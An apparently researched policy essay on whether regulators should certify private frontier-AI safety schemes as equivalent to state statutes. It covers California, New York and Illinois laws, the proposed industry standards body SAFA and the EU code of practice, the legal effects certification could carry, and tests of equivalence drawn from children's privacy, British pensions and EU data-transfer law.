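# Certifying Private AI Safety Schemes as Equivalent to Legal Requirements

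## What it means to certify a private safety scheme

A private AI safety scheme is a set of safety rules and checks, sometimes backed by a shared fund, that AI companies or a non-government body run. Some US states have also begun to regulate the most capable AI systems, and the same companies can be subject to both. Certification of equivalence is one way to coordinate the two. A public authority examines the private scheme and formally decides whether it protects people as well as a named legal requirement does. If the authority decides that it does, a company can cite its membership of the scheme instead of showing that it followed the statute.

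Roughly, then, a group of AI developers runs its own safety scheme and asks the regulator to count membership as obeying the law. The regulator is whichever public authority has the power to grant or refuse the certificate. The scheme operator is the body that writes the scheme's rules, admits members and deals with those who break the rules. A participant is a developer that has joined the scheme. Verifiers are outside people or bodies who check whether participants meet the rules. The term covers auditors, who mostly examine a company's procedures and records, and evaluators, who test the models themselves. The statutory benchmark is the legal requirement against which the scheme is compared.

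These roles are less distinct in practice than by definition. An operator may want to do its own testing, and the participants may fund everyone except the regulator.

### Equivalence and the arrangements that resemble it

Suppose a statute gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to a state agency. A private scheme has no such deadline, but its participants let outside evaluators read their incident logs in real time. To certify the scheme as equivalent, the regulator has to conclude that the public is no worse off under the scheme than under the statute. The regulator therefore has to judge the whole scheme, including how good the evaluators are and what happens to a participant that hides something from them.

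Under delegation, the 72-hour rule stays in place and the state has a private body apply it. That body might receive the reports, inspect the companies and perhaps punish late filers. Nobody has to judge whether its rules are as good as the state's, because it applies the state's rules.

When a state accredits an auditor, it decides that the auditor is competent and independent, but it doesn't assess the rules the auditor checks companies against. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes two laws California now has in this area. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. An accredited auditor can correctly report that a company follows a poor set of rules, so a state-registered auditor's approval of a developer's scheme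 doesn't show the regulator that the scheme's rules are adequate.

Plain self-regulation has no legal effect. In late September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They met officials again on December 3. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. Missing these deadlines is not in itself an offence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* described the White House as weighing whether to give the accord legal force, which suggests that the accord had none at the time.

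The Paris call for AI safety and security is in a similar position. Ten AI companies endorsed it alongside Canada and five other countries, and agreed to allow some independent testing of their models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that nobody had yet made clear how the commitments would be enforced.

### What the three state laws require

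A private scheme can be certified as equivalent to the law only if a statute sets requirements to compare it with. Tam notes in *United States* that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports and testing before release, but that none had become law by late November 2026. The benchmarks are therefore state laws. California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025. New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois added SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026.

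All three target a small number of companies. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains that most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers". These companies train a model with more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps) and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold has fewer duties. In California, it must still publish a transparency report before deploying a frontier model and report critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

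The central duty is to publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document in which the developer states how it identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks from its models. California defines catastrophic risk by harm on the scale of 50 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The definition lists help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human intervention, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

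Large developers must also send the state assessments of the risks from models they use only internally, every quarter unless they agree on another schedule. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance. California and Illinois also forbid retaliation against employees who report dangers. The other main differences between the three laws concern timing, penalties and audits.

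| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
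| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of this kind. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The audit report must address whether the developer substantially complied with the law, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The law also lets a developer rely on a designated federal standard in place of some state duties. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act.

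Most of these duties require a developer to write something down, publish it and keep to it. The developer chooses much of what its framework contains, and legislatures have set few fixed limits on what a model may be able to do at release. A private scheme with firm testing rules could therefore easily be stricter than the statute about how a developer must behave, while requiring less disclosure to the state and the public.

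### The private schemes of 2026

The oldest private arrangement is the framework, which companies began publishing voluntarily in September 2023, well before any state required one. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had done so at the time of its review. On its own, a framework is barely a scheme in the sense used here, since each company writes its own, runs it and is the only participant.

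A newer arrangement places outside evaluators inside the company. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He committed Anthropic to giving third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduced part of the pledge. Until then, evaluators usually had much less access. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, described evaluators who got access at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, and for one release at a time. Permanent access would end the restriction to one release, but it would not obviously end the company's discretion, because the company could still withdraw a unilateral pledge.

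The most ambitious plan is to create a common standards body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published proposals for regulating frontier AI within five weeks of one another. All three wanted independent outsiders to test models before release, and a single body to set standards and certify compliance. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* pointed out that the three proposals differed over how much power the federal government should hold.

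The version that caught on came from Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a US body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The federal government would oversee the body, industry would provide most of its money, and its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. The body would set benchmarks that define a frontier model. Developers of such models would at first submit them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattack and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market.

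### FINRA and the planned AI body

FINRA regulates brokerage firms in the United States. Federal law authorised its creation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's markets regulator, supervises it, although the industry pays for it and it is not formally part of the government. FINRA can draft its own rules, but the SEC has to approve them, as the law professor Andrew Tuch explained in Le360 (2026). Members of the public outnumber industry representatives on its board. The arrangement is closest to delegation rather than self-regulation, although FINRA does more than apply rules that the state has written. The SEC's approval makes FINRA's rules binding on brokers, but it does not involve comparing a private rulebook with a public one and declaring them equally good.

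For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the US government seemed likely to build something similar for AI. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. In July the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. Its funding, its tests and the SEC's exact role were unsettled.

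Officials got as far as circulating a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organisation for the companies that make state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The draft did not win enough support inside the administration, partly, it seems, because of opposition from within the industry. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had advised Trump against the idea. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributed the stall to public objections from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find a consensus in the industry before the government became involved.

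OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

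Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* gives the fullest list of SAFA's intended tasks. SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before deployment, write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and define what the companies' existing voluntary commitments mean in practice. The working group had not agreed whether SAFA should also test models itself, alongside the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers either.

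No launch of SAFA had been reported by early December 2026. It was then still a plan, with no public rulebook or settled membership, so a regulator could not have certified it even if a statute had allowed it. The companies have kept the industry funding and common standards of the FINRA model. At least for now, they have had to do without the statute and the supervisor with power to reject a rule, which give FINRA's rules their force.

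### The case for an industry body, and the case against

Supporters first argue that a private body could respond to a new kind of danger in weeks. Hassabis wants the tests revised perhaps every quarter, with benchmarks dropped as models outgrow them. The California law, by contrast, ties its coverage to a fixed count of training operations. The state's Department of Technology can recommend a new definition, but only the legislature can adopt it. A private body would also test what a model can do, which is a better guide to danger than how much computing power went into it.

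A private scheme may also have better access to expertise. People who can test frontier models well are scarce, and many of them work for the companies that build the models. Industry could fund their salaries and the computing power that large-scale tests need. Some members of the SAFA working group believe that the government's testing centre lacks the resources to test models thoroughly. They have an interest in believing this, but the Council on Foreign Relations paper, whose authors include former government AI officials, also describes expertise as increasingly concentrated in the private sector.

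The companies also have a more immediate reason to favor a standing body with known tests, which would at least be more predictable than recent government interventions. In June 2026 US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models, and OpenAI significantly changed one of its own at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the interventions excessive.

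The main objection is that regulated companies would write the rules. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that developers' knowledge should inform the standards, but argues that those who might gain from weak oversight must not set them. As evidence, it cites developers that retreated from their own safety commitments over the previous year. Recommendations that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published in November 2026 also say the state should set the baseline, with independent verification on top.

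This objection seems to me-too easily to slide past the argument from expertise, which it does not really answer.

The two sides are partly talking about different jobs: testing models and deciding what counts as a pass. The industry's knowledge of how to test a model is a reason to involve it in testing, but a much weaker reason to let it decide what counts as a pass. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis would fund the two jobs separately, using only non-industry money to define "safe" and "tested" and the companies' money for shared testing equipment. Evaluators could still have some conflicts of interest, but the companies would not be funding the decision where their money could do the most harm.

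Other critics worry about the effect on competitors. Taha's *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body* reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading US laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute made a milder criticism in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks many of the safety concerns are sincere, but that the companies voicing them also face pressure from cheaper models that anyone can download and run. Le360 reported that even a purely private body would need a law, partly to protect its members from accusations of collusion.

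The critics want different remedies. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for binding international rules, while Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and would leave each company responsible for its own products.

Hassabis responds to concerns about exclusion by saying that start-ups and academic groups without frontier models would be exempt. But his test is based on capability and has no revenue threshold, so a small company with a very capable model could fall under the private body while escaping the main duties of the state laws. Developers of open models also fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry set by their rivals. A developer loses little by staying outside while the body has no legal standing. Once membership counts as compliance, members gain a way to comply with the law that outsiders lack, and a regulator would have to examine the scheme's admission rules as closely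 as its safety rules.

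## Deciding what a certificate does in law

How much a developer gains from joining a certified scheme depends on the certificate's effect when someone sues the developer. The judge might consider it as one document among many, or it might end the case. Since early 2025, legislators in California and Illinois have drafted bills close to both extremes, while the European Union has chosen a middle position.

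A certificate could affect two kinds of lawsuit. The state can sue a developer for breaking a safety statute, usually to collect a civil penalty. A person injured by an AI system can sue the developer for compensation, most often for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Most of the political argument has been about injured people's lawsuits, even though a certificate of equivalence compares a scheme with a statute and so would presumably affect mainly the state's.

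### From evidence to immunity

Suppose a model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient who is harmed as a result sues the developer. The developer belongs to a certified scheme, but the regulator should not have certified the scheme because its tests for cyberattack abilities were poor.

At its weakest, a certificate is just evidence. The patient has to prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury, as in any other negligence case. The developer can show the court its certificate, and the patient can call an expert to explain what was wrong with the tests. The regulator's mistake does fairly little damage to the patient's case, though probably some, since a jury may trust a government's approval more than it deserves.

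A rebuttable presumption goes further. The court must accept that the developer took reasonable care until the patient produces evidence that it didn't. The patient already carries the burden of proof in a negligence case, so the presumption's practical effect depends on how much evidence is needed to rebut it. If any credible contrary evidence is enough, the presumption mainly ends weak cases early. If the patient has to persuade the court that the certificate was wrong, they will need test results and internal messages that only the developer has, and could lose a good claim because they can't get them.

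Deemed compliance settles whether the developer obeyed the statute. A state attorney general who wants a penalty has to prove that the developer broke the scheme's rules, and proving that the rules were too weak doesn't help. The patient's claim may well survive, because American courts generally treat obedience to a safety statute as evidence of care but not conclusive proof. But the patient can no longer argue that the developer broke the law, which in many states goes a long way towards establishing negligence. Illinois already has a clause of this type for developers that follow a designated federal standard.

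Deemed compliance is stronger than a presumption because nobody can rebut it. It may still leave an injured person better off than a presumption of reasonable care would, if it covers only duties owed to the state. A legislature that wants this result should write that limit into the statute, or developers will argue that deemed compliance also shows they took reasonable care.

Immunity ends the patient's claim as soon as the developer proves that it held a certificate. There is usually an exception, such as one for deliberate harm, but the patient has to prove that it applies. If it doesn't, the patient gets nothing from the developer, even if everyone now agrees that the regulator should have refused the certificate.

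### How sure the regulator should be

The more law a certificate displaces, the stronger the proof of equivalence should be, because a mistake would do more harm. Let *p* be the probability that the scheme is equivalent, *B* the public benefit of certifying it if it is, and *L* the public loss from certifying it if it isn't. Certifying is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *L*/(*B* + *L*). If the loss equals the benefit, the regulator needs to be more than 50% sure. If the loss is nine times the benefit, it needs to be more than 90% sure. No regulator will have exact figures for these quantities, but the required certainty rises as the loss grows relative to the benefit.

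The loss from approving an inadequate scheme grows with the certificate's legal effect, partly because courts can find mistakes. When a certificate is only evidence, each lawsuit is another chance for somebody to discover that the scheme's tests were poor. Immunity stops the lawsuit before anyone examines the tests, so the regulator has to be right the first time. Immunity also gives developers less reason to do more than the scheme requires, because they can't lose a negligence case. This matters most when the scheme requires too little.

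This argument leaves out the effect on participation. A certificate that does more for developers may persuade more of them to join, and if the scheme is good, each new participant benefits the public. *B* then rises along with *L*, and the conclusion holds only if *L* rises faster. Supporters of strong legal protection think hardly any developers would join without it. Much the same disagreement has gone on in California for eighteen months.

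### California's SB 813, from immunity to evidence

SB 813, the law behind California's independent verification organizations (IVOs), was much more ambitious when Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it. His office announced at the time that developers who met the standards of private, non-profit panels, which the bill called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs), would be eligible for "certain legal protections". The protections shrank as the bill moved through the legislature.

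| Version | Who checks the AI systems | Effect on an injured person's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | MROs, designated by the Attorney General | Complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 1, 2025 | MROs, designated by the Attorney General | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 5, 2026 | IVOs, designated by a new state commission | No protection listed |
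| July 2026 committee amendments | Auditors and IVOs, using standards that the commission publishes or a statute creates | An audit is relevant evidence, but not conclusive |
| Signed September 9, 2026 | IVOs, designated by the Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant evidence, but not conclusive |

In the March 2025 version of the bill, an MRO was effectively a scheme operator. It would write its own plan for testing and certifying AI models, and the Attorney General would decide whether the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". That decision resembled a certificate of equivalence, except that the bill gave the Attorney General no statutory benchmark to compare the plan against. MRO certification would have displaced the ordinary duty of care, which applies to everybody in California.

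The most thorough criticism came from staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on April 29. They noted that the defence would protect both the developer of a certified system and anyone who used it. They imagined a company that buys certified software for self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and puts the vehicles on public streets anyway. If one of the vehicles killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue either the company or the developer. The bill's main remedy was for the Attorney General to revoke the MRO's designation, which would not help the family.

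The analysts also thought that immunity would discourage companies from looking for dangers in the certified models they deployed. Only intentional misconduct would remain punishable, so a company would be legally safer not knowing about the dangers. MROs would compete for clients and might lower their standards to win them. In the analysts' view, SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a minimum standard for safety, whereas SB 813 would in practice set a maximum, since developers would do just enough to keep their certification.

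A coalition of consumer and children's groups pointed out that the defence depended on whether the system was certified when the injury occurred. A developer could therefore keep its protection even if the MRO had begun to decertify its model, or the Attorney General had taken steps to remove the MRO's designation.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people bringing such claims, made the legal point I would consider central if the choice were only about compensation.

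They argued that courts can already take good private standards into account. A developer can tell the court that it followed an MRO's good standards, and injured people shouldn't lose their claims because of bad ones. On this view, immunity changes the outcome mainly when the certificate was a mistake. The argument leaves out the value of predictability, since a developer deciding whether to release a model can't know how a jury will judge the standards several years later. But that predictability is worth much less to the public if the standards turn out to be poor.

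Industry groups also opposed the bill, but for different reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" had no objective meaning, and that the Attorney General's office lacked technical expertise. Fathom, a non-profit, sponsored the bill, and the analysts pointed out that it hoped to become an MRO itself.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption, and the committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 0. The new version protected only developers. An injured person could overcome the presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption", which seems a fairly low standard, although judges would have to decide how much evidence was enough. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that the change could make trials more complex, and that each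 eight-hour day in court costs about $10,500. A presumption saves less legal argument than one might hope, because the parties can still dispute whether it has been rebutted.

The bill stalled in 2025. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* that a refined version would return in 2026 with a different type of legal protection. By January, the bill apparently offered no legal protection. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) mentions none in its summary of the bill, and the trade association TechNet objected that the new framework "lacks clear incentives".

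The clause about evidence was one of the July amendments in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). By then the consumer groups were no longer listed as opponents of the bill, and the remaining registered opponents were business associations. Further amendments on August 24 removed the state commission and its power to set standards. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Assembly passed the bill 67–6 on August 30, and the Senate accepted the changes 39–0 the same day.

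The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, applies when someone claims that an AI system caused harm. The fact that an audit took place according to a standard identified under the law is then "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause does not require a favourable result, so an injured person could presumably cite a critical audit, just as a developer could cite a good one. Under the law, nobody has to undergo an audit to develop or deploy AI in California, and failing to follow a standard does not by itself create liability.

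Courts won't be able to use the clause for some time, because the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs, and working groups still have to help identify the standards. The Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), an opposition letter from a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, pointed out that the bill didn't specify who formally identifies a standard or how a court should decide which one applies. The enacted text doesn't answer these questions either. Once courts can use the clause, it will only give a developer an argument to make.

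### Illinois's SB 3444 and protection by agreement

Illinois considered a much stronger effect in 2026. Under SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through weapons of mass destruction or criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. To qualify for this protection, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol before releasing the model.

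Because the bill removed liability only for disasters above the threshold, a developer whose carelessness injured 90 people could have faced lawsuits from all of them, while one that injured 110 might have faced none.

The bill also offered a substitute for some of this paperwork. A developer with a similar safety protocol would be deemed to meet the conditions if it either agreed to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU's code of practice or signed an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation. Deemed compliance therefore brought immunity, because meeting the conditions removed liability. The drafting could have been clearer, but the sensible reading is that developers who acted intentionally or recklessly would still have been liable.

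Neither substitute required a good result. The developer had to agree to be bound by the European requirements, but nobody had to confirm that it was following them. The federal agreement had to allow testing, but the model didn't have to pass. The bill also didn't require any Illinois official to decide whether either arrangement protected people as well as the state's own conditions. It gave the strongest legal effect on the basis of very little proof, which is close to the reverse of what the arithmetic above supports.

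*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic's head of state government relations called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Two law professors also criticized it. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law on highly dangerous activities typically disregards the defendant's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University thought the bill would give developers near-total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

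Experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, and it appears to have gone no further. The legislature instead passed SB 315, which both companies publicly supported. That law has no comparable protection against injured people's claims.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts the burden of proof on the developer from the start. Providers of general-purpose AI models must be able to show the European Commission that they meet their duties. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk. Articles 53 and 55 give providers several ways to demonstrate compliance.

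One is to follow a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the current code, with contributions from companies, academics and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Commission and a board of member states' representatives then assessed it as adequate. This assessment is probably the nearest thing in AI law to a certificate of equivalence, because a public authority compared a voluntary set of rules with named legal duties and found that the rules covered the duties. However, the EU's AI Office organised the drafting, so the code is not really a private scheme. By the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so its legal effect is near the bottom of the range, close to that of California's clause.

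A harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would have a stronger legal effect than the code. A developer that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means the Commission must treat it as compliant unless there is evidence to the contrary. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a standard on cybersecurity would not help a developer with its duty to report incidents. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to be available yet, so for now the code is the main way for developers to show compliance.

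A company that uses neither has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta took this route when it declined to sign the code in 2025. In guidelines published that July, the Commission suggested that such companies compare their own measures with the code and explain the gaps. It also warned that they might receive more requests for information than signatories. This route is lawful but involves more work, and the company can't be sure in advance that its approach will satisfy the Commission.

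Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can still fine a company that signs the code, but it must take the company's commitments under the code into account when setting the amount. The Act also gives signatories no immunity from claims by people they injure. Other laws govern compensation, so a mistake in the Commission's assessment of the code would mostly weaken public enforcement.

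### Would developers join for less?

Under Fathom's proposal, companies would accept a higher standard of care in return for lower legal risk. Freedman argued that this would produce a system with less risk than the industry standard. If he is right that companies need this incentive, a regulator that is cautious about granting legal protection could end up with a good scheme that no company joins.

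The evidence so far is mixed, but it doesn't suggest that developers need anything like immunity. TechNet saw no clear incentive in the January 2026 version of SB 813. Seven months later, however, the Business Software Alliance argued that telling courts to consider audits would, in practice, pressure companies to obtain them defensively. It asked the legislature to make clear that the absence of an audit could not establish fault. The alliance was trying to stop the bill and had a reason to exaggerate the pressure, but its objection would make little sense if it expected the provision to have no effect.

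The European code offers better evidence, because companies have had to choose whether to sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed in exchange for simpler dealings with the Commission and somewhat more legal certainty. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. However, these companies already had binding duties under the AI Act, and without the code they would have had to devise their own way to prove compliance. California's audits are voluntary, and a developer that skips them does not have to prove compliance another way.

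This difference matters for certificates of equivalence, which always replace a statutory duty. Relief from that duty is worth something even if injured people keep all their rights. The argument for stronger rewards is more persuasive for a purely voluntary scheme, which replaces no such duty. Even then, a presumption that ordinary evidence can rebut would be more proportionate than immunity.

A regulator could also increase the legal effect gradually, much as Hassabis would phase in compulsory testing. During a new scheme's first few years, its certificates might count only as evidence. Once the regulator had inspected enough participants to know whether the scheme worked, it could deem certified developers to comply with the state's requirements. Developers would have a reason to join early and help the scheme succeed, while people injured in the meantime could still bring claims.

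## Choosing the test of equivalence

Once the regulator knows the legal effect of its certificate, it has to decide what "as good as the statute" means. The same scheme can pass under one reading and fail under another.

In the earlier example, a statute sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while a private scheme has no deadline but lets evaluators read incident logs in real time. Suppose the statute also requires a yearly outside audit and protects employees who report dangers. The scheme has no rule about employees, but its evaluators work inside each company all year and can see every model, which is far more scrutiny than a yearly audit.

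Under a line-by-line test, each rule in the scheme has to match or exceed the corresponding duty in the statute. This scheme fails on reporting and employees, however good its evaluators are. A whole-scheme test lets strengths offset weaknesses, so the regulator could certify the scheme if it thought the constant evaluation was worth more than the missing rules. Under an outcome test, the scheme can use any means it likes, provided the public gets the same level of protection. This scheme passes if its evaluators catch dangers in time.

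Each test also lets through a different kind of bad scheme. A scheme that copies the statute faithfully can pass a line-by-line test and then be run badly. A scheme with a serious gap can pass a whole-scheme test, and a scheme can pass an outcome test because the regulator predicted its results wrongly. Older fields of law have used tests similar to all three.

### Line by line: children's privacy in the United States

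The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wrote the detailed rule and enforces it. The act also lets industry groups and others submit their own programmes for FTC approval. A company that follows an approved programme is deemed to comply with the main requirements of the FTC's rule.

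Under the rule, a programme must ensure that its members provide "substantially the same or greater protections for children" as the rule does. The applicant sends the FTC its full guidelines and a comparison of each provision of the rule with the matching provision of the guidelines. The FTC invites public comment and has 180 days to issue a decision with written reasons. If a programme had excellent data security but gave parents no way to see what a company held about their child, the rule's provision on parental access would have no match in the guidelines, and the security wouldn't make up for that.

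The word "substantially" allows some differences in wording and methods. The rule is also flexible about how companies obtain consent, an area where technology changes quickly. It lists acceptable methods, such as a signed form or a credit card payment, but its basic requirement is that the method be reasonably calculated to ensure that the person consenting is the child's parent. Since 2013, an approved programme has been able to accept a new method that meets this requirement. A line-by-line test can therefore include a requirement that specifies only a result.

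A programme's rules can match the legal text even if nobody supervises its members, so the programme must also review each member at least once a year and discipline those that break the rules. Even so, the FTC has had to deal with approved programmes that checked their members poorly.

For AI, the larger problem is that a line-by-line test is only as demanding as the statute. Such a test works well for a reporting deadline but less well for a frontier AI framework, because the state laws require developers to describe their approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but let developers set the thresholds. A scheme could therefore pass the test by requiring only a vague description of each topic.

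### Whole scheme: British company pensions

From 1978 to 2016, British employers could take their staff out of the additional part of the state pension if the company's own pension scheme was good enough. Employers and staff then paid less National Insurance, the payroll charge that helps fund state pensions.

Until 1997, a company scheme had to give each individual member a guaranteed minimum pension, roughly equal to the state pension that the member had given up. For work from April 1997 onwards, the Pensions Act 1995 replaced this guarantee with the reference scheme test. Parliament described an imaginary pension scheme, and company schemes had to provide pensions "broadly equivalent to, or better than" the imaginary scheme's. A scheme met this standard if, and only if, an actuary, normally its own, certified that it did.

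The imaginary scheme paid a pension from age 65, and half of it to a surviving spouse. The formula for the member's yearly pension was:

yearly pension = (*N* ÷ 80) × 0.9 × *E*

*N* is the number of years worked, up to a maximum of 40. *E* is the member's average yearly earnings between a lower and an upper limit, taken over the last three tax years.

Suppose the lower limit is £5,000 and a member earns £30,000 a year for 20 years. *E* is £25,000, so the reference pension is 20/80 × 0.9 × £25,000, or £5,625 a year. The member's real scheme ignores the first £12,000 of earnings but pays one-sixtieth of the rest for each year worked, which comes to 20/60 × £18,000, or £6,000 a year. This member is better off under the real scheme because its higher rate more than makes up for the larger deduction.

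A colleague who earns £15,000 does much worse. The reference pension is £2,250 a year, but the real scheme pays £1,000. Everyone who earns less than about £26,500 loses. The actuary could still certify the scheme, because the regulations required it to do well enough for only 90% of members. If eight of the company's 100 employees earned £15,000, the scheme would pass. The 90% rule limited how many people could lose, but not how much they lost or whether they were the lowest paid. The test also measured only what a scheme promised, so it did little to protect members whose employers later went bankrupt with the pension fund short of money.

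An AI regulator would find this kind of trade harder to judge than an actuary did. The actuary could add up gains and losses because a pound gained from a faster rate is worth the same as a pound lost to a larger deduction, but safety measures often depend on each other. For example, the state may be able to act on an incident only if someone detects it and then reports it. If each step works 70% of the time under the statute, the state hears about 49% of incidents (0.7 × 0.7). A private scheme that detects every incident but reports only 45% of them has a higher average score, 72.5% against 70%, but the state hears about fewer incidents.

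With the same scores, the scheme would do better than the statute if the two measures worked independently and either could stop an incident alone. The scheme would then stop every incident, while the statute would miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The regulator therefore needs to know how the safety measures interact before it lets one compensate for another. In particular, good testing inside a company can't make up for failing to tell the state about an emergency that needs a public response.

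### Outcome: the Schrems judgments

European data protection law restricts transferring personal data outside the EU. The European Commission can permit transfers to a country after finding that the country provides "adequate" protection. In 2000 the Commission made such a finding for Safe Harbour, an arrangement in which American companies certified to the US Commerce Department that they followed certain privacy principles. The Federal Trade Commission could act against companies that broke their promises.

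Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained about Facebook's transfers of his data to the United States, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In October 2015 the Court held that a country's protection had to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not identical. The country could use different means, so long as they proved effective in practice. The Commission had to examine both the content of the country's rules and how the country ensured compliance, and check periodically that its finding of equivalence was still justified.

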